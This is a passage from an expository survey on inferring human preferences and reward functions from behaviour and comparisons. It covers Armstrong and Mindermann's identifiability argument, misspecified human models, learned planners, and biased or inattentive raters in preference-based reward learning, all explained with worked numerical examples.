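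These considerations are weaker than the theorem. We can sometimes learn more from an account than from the policy, even when the account is no longer than the shortest program for the policy. For example, suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead and counts the pieces. A full table of its moves would be enormous, so the shortest description of its behaviour probably consists of the search rule and the value of each piece. From that description, we can also work out how large the program's mistakes are, without adding anything to it. The degenerate pairs would need the same description plus a few extra lines, so a preference for simplicity would favour the sensible account, although the sign of the piece values would still be in doubt.

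Human behaviour might work the same way. Nobody has found a simple method for inferring wants from behaviour, which is some evidence that it doesn't. That evidence isn't strong, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of Omar and everything else takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps for building the degenerate pairs be short, but how short is a matter of intuition. They can't formally define a "sensible" account, and they note that a definition would probably solve the original problem, because a computer could then search for an account that satisfied it.

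The first theorem therefore holds without any of these qualifications, and the problem with signs is nearly as secure. Favouring simplicity would plausibly steer a learner to a degenerate account, but this has not been proven.

### Christiano's "easy" problem

Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper on comparisons, reaches a similar conclusion with a more practical argument. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post on the Alignment Forum, he imagines a learner that has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that must find "any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy version because it removes the usual limits on data and computing power, and he thinks it remains wide open.

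The usual way to improve a model is to make it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only copies them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a machine needs a model of their mistakes, which determines what to keep and what to discard. For Christiano, this error model is therefore the central problem, and we can't use predictive accuracy to judge whether we have a good one.

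Mistakes are much easier to identify when there is a standard of success independent of the person's behaviour, as in chess. A model that perfectly predicts a weak player will play weakly, but the rules define winning, so a computer can identify the player's mistakes. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains where people are approximately rational, such as driving from one place to another. Designing a city or running a company affects many areas of life, and there is no agreed measure of success for identifying mistakes.

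He also doubts that describing human imperfections would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. Human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes, and it isn't clear that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. If the brain contains no component that corresponds to a reward function, even the shortest program for a person's behaviour might not divide into wants and planning. People would then have to decide which parts of the program to respect and which to correct.

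### Assumptions that observers share

People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, even though the first theorem applies to them as much as to a computer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. If researchers could give a learner the same assumptions, it could also rule out the anti-rational Omar.

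This is probably the most promising reply, at least for ordinary cases. Almost everyone would agree that a person who buys coffee every day and complains when it runs out wants coffee. But people agree less as cases get harder. Participants divided almost evenly over the diner who ate two donuts and took a detour to the café. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A learner with one group's assumptions would reach different conclusions from a learner with the other's.

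The assumptions are also hard to write down, even though recognising that a friend is being stubborn feels simple. Recognising a face feels simple too, and it took decades to program computers to do that.

### Priors from evolution and cognitive science

A learner might instead get its assumptions about planning from science. One proposal treats apparent biases as sensible ways to use limited time and brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. A learner could then give a higher prior probability to planners that would have worked well in those environments. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. A learner that followed this reasoning strictly would classify contraception as a mistake.

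Evolution can't settle the sign of the reward function either. Natural selection acts on what an animal does, and an animal that reliably minimises an internal number behaves exactly like one that maximises the number's negative. We could rule out the anti-rational Omar by defining "wanting" something as tending to pursue it. That definition seems reasonable, but we would be choosing what the word means without learning anything about Omar.

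Laboratory experiments can measure how strongly irrelevant numbers, such as people's social security numbers, affect what they will pay for chocolate. But researchers need a standard of correct choice before they can call the effect a bias. Most people would accept that social security numbers shouldn't matter here, but they agree less about how much someone should care about next year compared with today.

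### Asking, and looking inside

Asking Omar what he wants doesn't settle the question, because the policy in the theorem covers everything he does, including what he says. "I love coffee" fits the rational account if he is being honest. It also fits the anti-rational account if he chooses his words, like his drinks, to work against what he wants, and the habit account if the sentence is another habit. To use a statement as evidence about what someone wants, the learner has to assume something about when people speak honestly and know what they want.

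That is still a good assumption to start from. When the smoker says he regrets each cigarette, most people would give this some weight. But the learner needs a rule for cases where words and actions conflict, and people's accounts of their own values aren't stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which changing the order of questions changed the answers.

Another possibility is to look at how a decision came about. In an appendix, they describe a poker player whose hand loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she stays in the game. She may want his money and reckon from the cards that he is unlikely to hold those two. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead to the same action in this hand. If she were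 a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confident betting.

This uses more data than the theorem allows, so it offers a way forward. But it works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" really represent those things. A human brain has no such labels, so someone would have to work out what its parts represent before inferring what the person wants.

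### Testing people instead of watching them

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an experiment can help once the observer has only a few explanations of a user's choices to choose from. It studies simulated users who repeatedly choose among options that either succeed or fail. The observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, and a biased user mistakes half of its failures for successes. She perceives a success rate of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. An unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time behaves exactly as she does, so the observer can't tell them apart by watching. In the simulations, several classification methods did no better than guessing which kind of user they were given.

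*Confirmation bias* is easier to expose. Biechy and colleagues also simulate users who become less likely to notice an option's failures the surer they are that it is good. The observer makes a user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. After 16 forced failures, the two types' choices overlapped by only about 10%. A version that let users choose freely took 27 rounds.

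Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they think fabricating results should be strictly prohibited. The same test can miss a fixed bias, for example when users overlook some successes but always notice failures. Biechy and colleagues' guarantees hold only for the kinds of user in their model. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner can already predict how everyone would respond to such a test, so the results could still fit an anti-rational user.

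Even a learner that knows the planner can have trouble separating wants from beliefs. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) examines people or machines that choose by expected utility, multiplying how probable an outcome seems by how much it is worth. Someone who gives a prize worth 10 a 50% chance values the gamble at 5, as does someone who gives a prize worth 20 a 25% chance. With realistic amounts of data on uncertain choices, a change in beliefs can almost completely hide a change in utilities. Offering gambles with known odds would help if people believe the odds they are told.

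### What the 2016 and 2017 methods take for granted

Both of the main methods avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because their designers chose the possible planners in advance.

Christiano and colleagues assume Boltzmann choice. If we reverse the signs of both β and every reward, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities, so no number of comparisons could show which version is right. Because the formula fixes β as positive, the method infers that raters want what they choose.

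Evans and colleagues allow for more kinds of mistake, but their list of agents includes no anti-rational diners and no diners who walk by habit alone. The 59% probability that the diner prefers the café is therefore conditional on the true explanation being on that list. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* infers a model's preferences together with how precisely it chooses, how often it repeats itself, how far it plans and how often it lapses, but someone also had to specify those four imperfections. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a learner can recover someone's wants, but they too first assume how that person learns.

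Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. Few people would object to assuming that β is positive, and a learner may need no other assumption for Omar's coffee. Evans and colleagues' rule that temptation doesn't count as a real preference is more controversial, and it determines what a machine would do for the smoker. More data can't justify either assumption, but once someone has decided how to interpret discounting, it can show how strongly the smoker discounts.

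Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions, combined with enough data, will let a learner infer the rest. They also warn against assuming too much, because a learner with the wrong model of a person can confidently make disastrous decisions.

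## What a wrong model of the person costs

A learner has to assume some model of how a person chooses, and any such model is wrong somewhere. Statisticians use *misspecification* to mean fitting data with a model that doesn't describe how the data arose. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward function, researchers can expect their estimates of what people want to improve as their models do. But if a small error can make the reward function wildly wrong, better models offer little protection.

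### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans listed ways this can go wrong in a 2017 post on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning. Some concern which actions were available to the person. If a learner's model includes an action the person couldn't have taken, the learner may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid that action. Even deciding what counts as an action is hard. Suppose a learner is given a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on what went on in his head, which the video doesn't show. If the learner uses a ready-made program to label actions, that program determines whether the blow counts as one.

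Other mistakes concern what the person knew. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Someone else keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. A model in which people never forget can't easily explain the resets, so the learner may conclude that the person intended them all along.

Long-term plans make it harder to infer what people want, because much of the available data consists of short snapshots of many people. Some companies hold long records of individuals, but mostly of what they do online. Such a record may show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she passed or the internship she got as a result.

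### Good predictions from the wrong values

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A learner that identifies the goal could predict every action, but if it gets a few details wrong, it could easily score below 99%.

Scoring the models by the probability they give to each action doesn't remove the problem. If the "enjoys boredom" model gives boring work a 99% chance every day, the model with the right goal beats it only if it gives the actual action a probability of at least 94.6% on average. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that someone who understands the goal should also predict finer details, such as which chapters the student reads. But they point out that language researchers once expected something similar. Linguistic theory describes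 sentences as trees, but models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models that used trees.

In this example, a change of circumstances would expose the error. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the wrong model predicts that the person will keep doing the boring work. But Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. The theory that he values smoking would still predict his behaviour correctly, so testing it in new circumstances wouldn't expose the error.

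### When a small error becomes a large one

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one alarming and one reassuring result. They measure the error in the learner's model by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is the average, over the person's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's. It is zero if the model is right. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true reward parameters and those that best fit the data.

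The alarming result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observations, any assumed model, and any positive limit on the divergence, however small, some possible person stays within that limit in every situation and under every reward function. Each observed action is the one that person was most likely to take, yet the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible.

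The proof gives the person a quirk at exactly the observed actions. Suppose someone sets a shower dial between 0 (cold) and 1 (hot). They want a cold shower, but are oddly prone to choosing settings in a band around 0.9 that is only a millionth of the dial wide. If each setting in the band is 1,000 times as likely as a typical one, these are the most likely settings, but the person chooses one only about once in a thousand showers. The learner's model, which leaves out the quirk, is therefore almost right. But if the learner sees only settings from the band, it will infer that the person likes hot showers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this construction is adversarial and unlikely to come up in practice.

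The reassuring result needs two assumptions. One is that a single reward function best explains the data under the person's true choice rule, which sets aside the problem of identifiability. The other is that the true and assumed policies are both *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against those parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. Then, on average over the data sets the person might produce:

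squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × divergence

Here the divergence is measured only in the situations that the person gets into, and only for their true reward function. With unlimited data, the true reward function fits the data worse than the best-fitting one by at most the divergence, under the learner's model. Log-concavity means that a reward function far from the best-fitting one must fit much worse, so the true reward function can't be far from the best-fitting one.

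For example, suppose walking is worth 1 more to Ines than the bus, and habit affects her choices as much as another 0.5 would. She walks 82% of the time, while a Boltzmann model with β = 1 and no habit predicts 73%. A learner using that model infers a gap of 1.5 between the two, so its squared error is 0.25. The divergence is about 0.021. If the gap must lie between −2 and 2, then c is about 0.105 and the formula limits the squared error to 0.39. Because the limit applies to the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the limit on the error itself.

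Hong and colleagues also work out how much particular biases can add to the divergence. For someone who undervalues the future, they use exponential discounting and prove:

divergence ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

The person multiplies rewards by γ₁ for each step of delay, but the learner assumes the factor is γ₂. This limit is also proportional to the error, but it can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it is about 670. If the unknown reward must lie between 1 and 4, the squared error can't exceed 9, so the result adds nothing unless c is above about 150.

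Log-concavity can also fail. It requires that once raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Beth, the sophisticated diner, violates this. With the numbers from her earlier example and the donut branch D1 closed, she takes the short route when the café's later reward is below about 16, because she is content to end up with a donut. Between 16 and 33 she takes the detour. Above 33 she takes the short route again, because she can now walk past the donuts. So the guarantee doesn't cover one of the agents that Evans and colleagues used to make their model more realistic.

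In experiments by Hong and colleagues, a wrong model of the person did less damage than in the worst case. They simulated people in small mazes who underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the model's divergence from the person. They also recorded ten people playing the game, trained a network to imitate them, and mixed increasing amounts of its behaviour into a near-optimal model. This steadily improved the estimate of where the player wanted to land.

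These results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number in its reward function. The researchers also improved the human model by adding the correct answer to it, which nobody can do when that answer is unknown. A modeller who adds one real bias but leaves out another may not see such steady progress.

### Errors that do no harm

Some wrong models of the person still lead to the right answer. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) set out to determine exactly which ones. They assume unlimited data and a finite number of states and actions. They also assume that the person can reach every state and never behaves in a way that is impossible under the learner's model. They judge the inferred reward function by two standards. The looser standard requires it to make the same policies optimal as the true reward function does, and the stricter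 requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

They prove a result about any learner whose model gives good enough answers when it is correct. Such a learner also gets good enough answers about a kind of person the model describes wrongly, exactly when that person, whatever their reward function, behaves as the model says someone with an equivalent reward function would. The learner then infers the equivalent function, which is good enough by definition.

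Under the stricter standard, two reward functions are equivalent if three kinds of change can turn one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The third, *potential shaping*, assigns a value Φ to each state and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it.

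A wrong β is therefore harmless by either standard, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Under the looser standard, a Boltzmann learner tolerates much stranger behaviour, as long as the person gives every action some probability and their most probable actions in each state are exactly the best ones. Suppose Omar prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, but presses the coffee button 50% of the time, water 30% and tea 20%, because the tea button is hard to see. The learner correctly infers that coffee is his favourite, but it ranks water above tea. A robot that relied on this ranking would bring him the wrong drink when the coffee ran out.

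A learner that assumes people act optimally tolerates no misspecification except in how they choose between equally good options. It infers a reward function for which the person's behaviour is optimal, and if that function has the same optimal policies as the person's own, the person must in fact be acting optimally. A Boltzmann learner fails by both standards if the smoker really prefers to abstain, because the action he takes most often isn't his best one.

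The same researchers' *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a small misspecification leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred reward, focusing on slight changes to the observed policy and wrong parameters in the choice model. A simple calculation shows why slight changes matter. If someone picks an option once in 1,000 times instead of once in 10,000, the probability differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the reward gap that a Boltzmann learner infers with β = 1 differs by ln 10, or about 2.3. Rare choices therefore need a much more accurate model than common ones.

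### What a bias can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that when the learner knew the type and degree of a person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes made the person's reward function easier to infer and sometimes harder.

Suppose Marta can have a small cake now or a large one later. The small one is worth 4 to her and the large one 10, but the learner knows only the value of the large one. The learner offers her the choice seven times, with waits of one to seven days for the large cake. If Marta were perfectly patient, she would wait every time, and the learner would find out only that the small cake is worth less than 10.

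Now suppose she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. The large cake is worth 10/2 = 5 to her with a wait of one day, and 10/3 ≈ 3.3 with a wait of two. She waits one day but takes the small cake whenever the wait is longer. A learner that knows how she discounts can infer that the small cake is worth between 3.3 and 5 to her, a much narrower range than it could infer if she were perfectly patient.

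She picks the small cake six times out of seven. A learner that treats her as patient but noisy, with β = 1, infers that the small cake is worth ln 6 ≈ 1.8 more than the large one, or 11.8. With β = 10, the estimate is 10.2. Both estimates get her preference backwards, and an assistant using either one would serve her the small cake even if the large one were ready.

The learner doesn't need to know k exactly to avoid this. If it assumes k = 0.5, it infers a value between 5 and 6.7, which is wrong but still ranks the two cakes correctly.

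Chan and colleagues used randomly generated decision problems and a simulated driving task to compare a learner that knew the person's type of irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10. The Boltzmann learner did much worse, and the gap between the two learners was much larger than the differences between types of irrationality. In one of the mazes, the Boltzmann learner makes the same mistake about a short-sighted person as it would about the diner who picked noodles without considering the distant café.

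### Learning the planner from data

If researchers can't list every bias, they might have the learner infer how a person plans. Shah and colleagues tested this idea in 2019. They motivate it with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because she underestimated the work. A learner that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

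They represent the planner as a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. A program can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, learning both from behaviour requires further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments, and each of their two algorithms makes one more assumption:

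1. Algorithm 1 assumes that the learner already knows what the person wanted in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then holds it fixed and finds the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the others.
2. Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

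They tested both on simulated agents in random mazes, with 8,000 demonstrations per experiment. The six basic agents were an optimal agent, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted agent, one that overestimated the chance that its moves would work as planned, and one that underestimated it. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, which makes 12 agents. The score is the reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four columns use the neural planner, and the last uses an exact one.

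| Agent | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner, assume optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Optimal, with noise | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Naive discounter | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Naive discounter, with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |

On average, learning the planner improved the score by 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann choice, and by about 20 points over assuming optimality. But the neural network is an imprecise planner. For five of the six agents without noise, the exact planner scored at least 96%, even though four of those agents were biased. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imprecise planning is much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

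That conclusion holds for agents without noise. With noise, the exact planner's score for an otherwise optimal agent fell to 9%, and its average over all 12 agents was lower than either algorithm's. These low scores came mostly from ruling out random mistakes, which a Boltzmann assumption would have allowed for. The comparison did not include an exact planner that allowed for noise, which might have beaten both algorithms.

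Another test removed Algorithm 2's training on an optimal agent. In mazes with the walls moved, the resulting learner predicted 71% of the naive discounter's actions, compared with 62% for the full algorithm, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Steinhardt and Evans describe this danger, in which a learner predicts behaviour better but is much worse at inferring values.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

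A learner can also look for signs that its model doesn't fit and ask the person about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who guides a robot arm to teach it to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

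To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁·θ₁·φ₁ + β₂·θ₂·φ₂ + …)

Here φ₁ measures the first feature along the path, such as distance from the laptop. θ₁ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β₁ is how consistently they attend to it. If β₁ is near zero, any value of θ₁ fits the demonstrations equally well.

People who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady. The program therefore measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, and compares this with the variation among simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assumes a high β for that feature and a low β for the rest, and it reverses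 these values for the original demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm, with the robot always naming the right feature. Demonstrations given after an explanation improved the result by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of rewards among the test paths. The result got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. Much of the gain came from the change in β. Without that change, demonstrations given after an explanation also made the result worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the change to all three groups of demonstrations, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The explanation therefore helped mainly by justifying the learner's new assumption about what people were attending to.

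Requesting new demonstrations also means more work for someone who has already struggled to give good ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks people to compare two paths instead. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it inferred about poorly taught ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of paths it expects to learn the most from, and the two paths usually differ on the poorly taught features.

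In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing comparisons by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with another 12 people, choosing better questions and explaining what to focus on each significantly improved the inferred rewards, and using both worked best. Participants rated the physical effort at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 in the earlier study with demonstrations. Overall workload was not significantly lower.

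But focusing on one feature has drawbacks. In simulations with a single poorly taught feature, explanations helped at first, but the results got worse as the questions continued. The simulated people compared only that feature, so the robot couldn't learn from their answers how to balance it against the others. The robot can also pick the wrong feature and discard something it had learned correctly. The study with people couldn't test this, because the researchers told the program which features had been poorly taught.

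Both methods detect inattention by looking for inconsistency, so they can miss a persistent error. Someone who misjudges distances and brings the cup too close to the laptop every time produces consistent demonstrations. The program will probably classify the cup's distance from the laptop as a well-taught feature, and the robot won't ask about it.

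## When raters' comparisons are biased or inattentive

The formula that Christiano and colleagues use assumes that raters prefer the clip with the higher total reward, and that mistakes become likely only when the totals are close. But some raters judge something other than the total, or overlook the difference that matters, so the learner can infer the wrong reward even from a large number of their answers.

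### Points scored and moves well chosen

Someone watching two clips of a chess game can tell that in one of them a player has just thrown away a queen. If the only reward comes from winning, both clips have a total reward of zero, so the usual formula predicts that the viewer will choose at random. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead judge how well the agent acts. They measure this by the clip's *regret*, which is how much of the reward available at the start the agent has given up by the end. When actions have predictable results:

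regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

Here R is the total reward during the clip, and V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given position. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability that a rater prefers each clip, using negative regret instead of total reward.

For example, suppose a delivery van loses 1 for every move, gains 1 for entering a square with a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. It starts five squares away, so V(start) is 45. One clip shows three moves towards the destination, and the other shows three moves in the opposite direction, the last onto a coin.

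| | Towards the destination | Away, onto a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −3 | −2 |
| Most reward still available at the end | 48 | 42 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |
| Chance of being preferred, by summed reward | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 99.3% | 0.7% |

When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from each action's expected outcome rather than its actual one. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

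To find out which model describes people better, they taught a delivery game of this kind to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The instructions gave every reward as an amount of money. Fifty participants passed the checks for understanding and attention and gave 1,812 answers about pairs of clips up to three moves long. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave a typical answer a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. Regret describes people better, but neither model predicts them well, partly because participants could answer "same" and the models never predict a tie.

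When the learner had few answers, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With many answers, both models succeeded, but the summed-reward model did so only when the data included comparisons that Knox and colleagues had collected solely to improve its results. Without those comparisons, it did worse than driving at random.

The problem comes from the arbitrary zero point. With 2 added to the reward for every move, the van gains 1 per move and does best by driving around forever. Comparisons in which one clip ends early can rule this out. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem is partly why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often make every episode the same length. They also prove that the regret model avoids it. If people compare clips by regret, unlimited comparisons determine a reward function with the same best policies as the people's own reward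 function.

If raters judge by regret but the learner adds up rewards, the learner will infer that each move's reward is minus its regret, which is zero for the best move and negative for the others. When actions have predictable results, this inferred reward equals the true reward plus the change in V. This is potential shaping, which Skalse and Abate count as harmless, so the van will still find its destination if the learner gets the zero point right. But the inferred reward depends on where the destination was, so if the destination moves, the inferred reward will still favour progress towards the old one.

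The regret model makes a stronger assumption about raters, that they can recognise good play, and Knox and colleagues expect this to hold less well where raters lack expertise. The model also takes more computation, because the learner has to work out the best policy for every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues used an approximation to make this manageable in a small grid.

### Changing the raters to fit the formula

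In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead keep the formula and try to change how people answer. Their participants also learned the rewards of a delivery game before comparing clips.

In one experiment, the screen showed participants each clip's summed reward or its regret. Their answers moved significantly towards the preference model that matched the number, although nobody told them to use it. This shows that people's answers can be influenced, but showing the number isn't a practical method, because calculating it requires already having the reward function.

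Teaching people to calculate either regret or summed reward is more practical. With ten people in each group, this training also moved answers significantly towards the matching model. The regret-trained group's answers produced better reward functions than an untrained group's. Answers from the group trained on summed reward produced worse reward functions than the untrained group's, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to limits on what comparisons based on summed reward can identify.

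The training carried over only partly to a second game, in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth. Training in summed reward still had a significant effect on people's answers, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people, and that group did report more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve people's answers, because untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted summed reward.

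The easiest intervention was to reword the question, which the researchers tested with nine people per group. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards summed reward. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider how well each clip turned out, including any luck. Instead, the question significantly shifted answers towards regret, which ignores luck. Wording matters, but with groups this small it is hard to predict the effect of a particular wording.

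Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. This is easy in their experiments because they told participants what everything was worth, so the correct answer is whatever the chosen formula gives for those amounts. Someone comparing two letters of condolence has no list of amounts and may work out what they think while answering. Instructions about how to judge could then change what they want as well as how they report it.

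Most developers of language models ask raters to compare single answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the models of preference are largely the same for such comparisons, but they expect the choice of preference model to matter more when raters compare longer sequences of actions by language models.

### Hard because close and hard because hidden

Agreeing on what to judge doesn't help raters who miss the difference between two options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes such raters with one extra term in the standard formula:

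log-odds of choosing option 1 = η + β·Δ

Here Δ is the true difference in reward between the options. The *default* η is a tendency to choose an option regardless of its reward, for example because it comes first or has a familiar format. The nonnegative factor β measures how much attention the rater gives the difference. It plays the same role as the rationality parameter, but it can vary between pairs because some differences are easier to notice than others.

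The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather only as much information as seems worth the effort. Xing shows that the formula follows exactly from that theory under certain conditions, and uses the formula as a simplification in other cases.

Suppose two pieces of medical advice read equally well, but one recommends a dangerous dose. The true difference is 4, but few raters check doses, so attention is 0.05 and the log-odds are their product, 0.2. In a second pair, both pieces of advice are safe and one is slightly clearer. The true difference is 0.2 and attention is 1, so the log-odds are also 0.2. Raters choose the better advice 55% of the time in both cases. Xing calls the first comparison hard because the difference is hidden and the second hard because the options are close. A Bradley–Terry reward model infers a gap of 0.2 for both, so it penalizes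 the dangerous dose no more than a slight lack of clarity.

If there is no default, enough raters will show which advice is better, but the number needed is proportional to 1/(βΔ)². By Xing's formula, limiting the risk of picking the wrong advice to 5% takes at least 82 answers in this example, and halving attention raises that to about 325. With a default, more answers can make the learner more certain of the wrong conclusion. For example, if the dangerous advice also looks more professional, and this lowers the log-odds of choosing the safe advice by 0.3, only 47.5% of raters will choose the safe advice.

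### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Even without defaults, uneven attention can put a whole set of options in the wrong order. Xing shows this with three options, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose they are solutions to a maths problem. A uses an unusual and elegant method. B uses the standard method but has a small gap in the argument. C is a copy of B with a glaring error added. Raters comparing B with C notice the error at once, but comparing either with A takes effort because the methods are so different.

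In the table, ε is a small positive number. The last column gives the differences between the scores of a reward model fitted to these comparisons.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Observed log-odds | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −⅔ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 2⅔ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 3⅓ε |

Most raters choose the better solution in every pair, yet no set of scores can reproduce their answers. The gap between A and C would have to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, which is 6ε, but the observed gap is only ε.

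The reward model has to compromise. For small ε and equal numbers of each comparison, minimising the cross-entropy loss is nearly the same as minimising the squared errors in the log-odds. If we set C's score to zero and call the other two scores a and b, the quantity to minimise is:

(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

At the minimum, 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8/3·ε and b = 10/3·ε, and B ranks first. Xing reports that the order stays the same at ε = 0.4, where 60% of raters prefer A to each of the others and 88% prefer B to C. The exact scores are then about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. B overtakes A because it is so obviously better than C.

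More raters wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities. But the result depends on which pairs the raters see. If nobody compares A with C, the fitted scores are 6ε, 5ε and 0, which is the right order. Adding the comparison of A with C makes the ranking wrong, even though most raters get that comparison right. A also comes first if raters compare it with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

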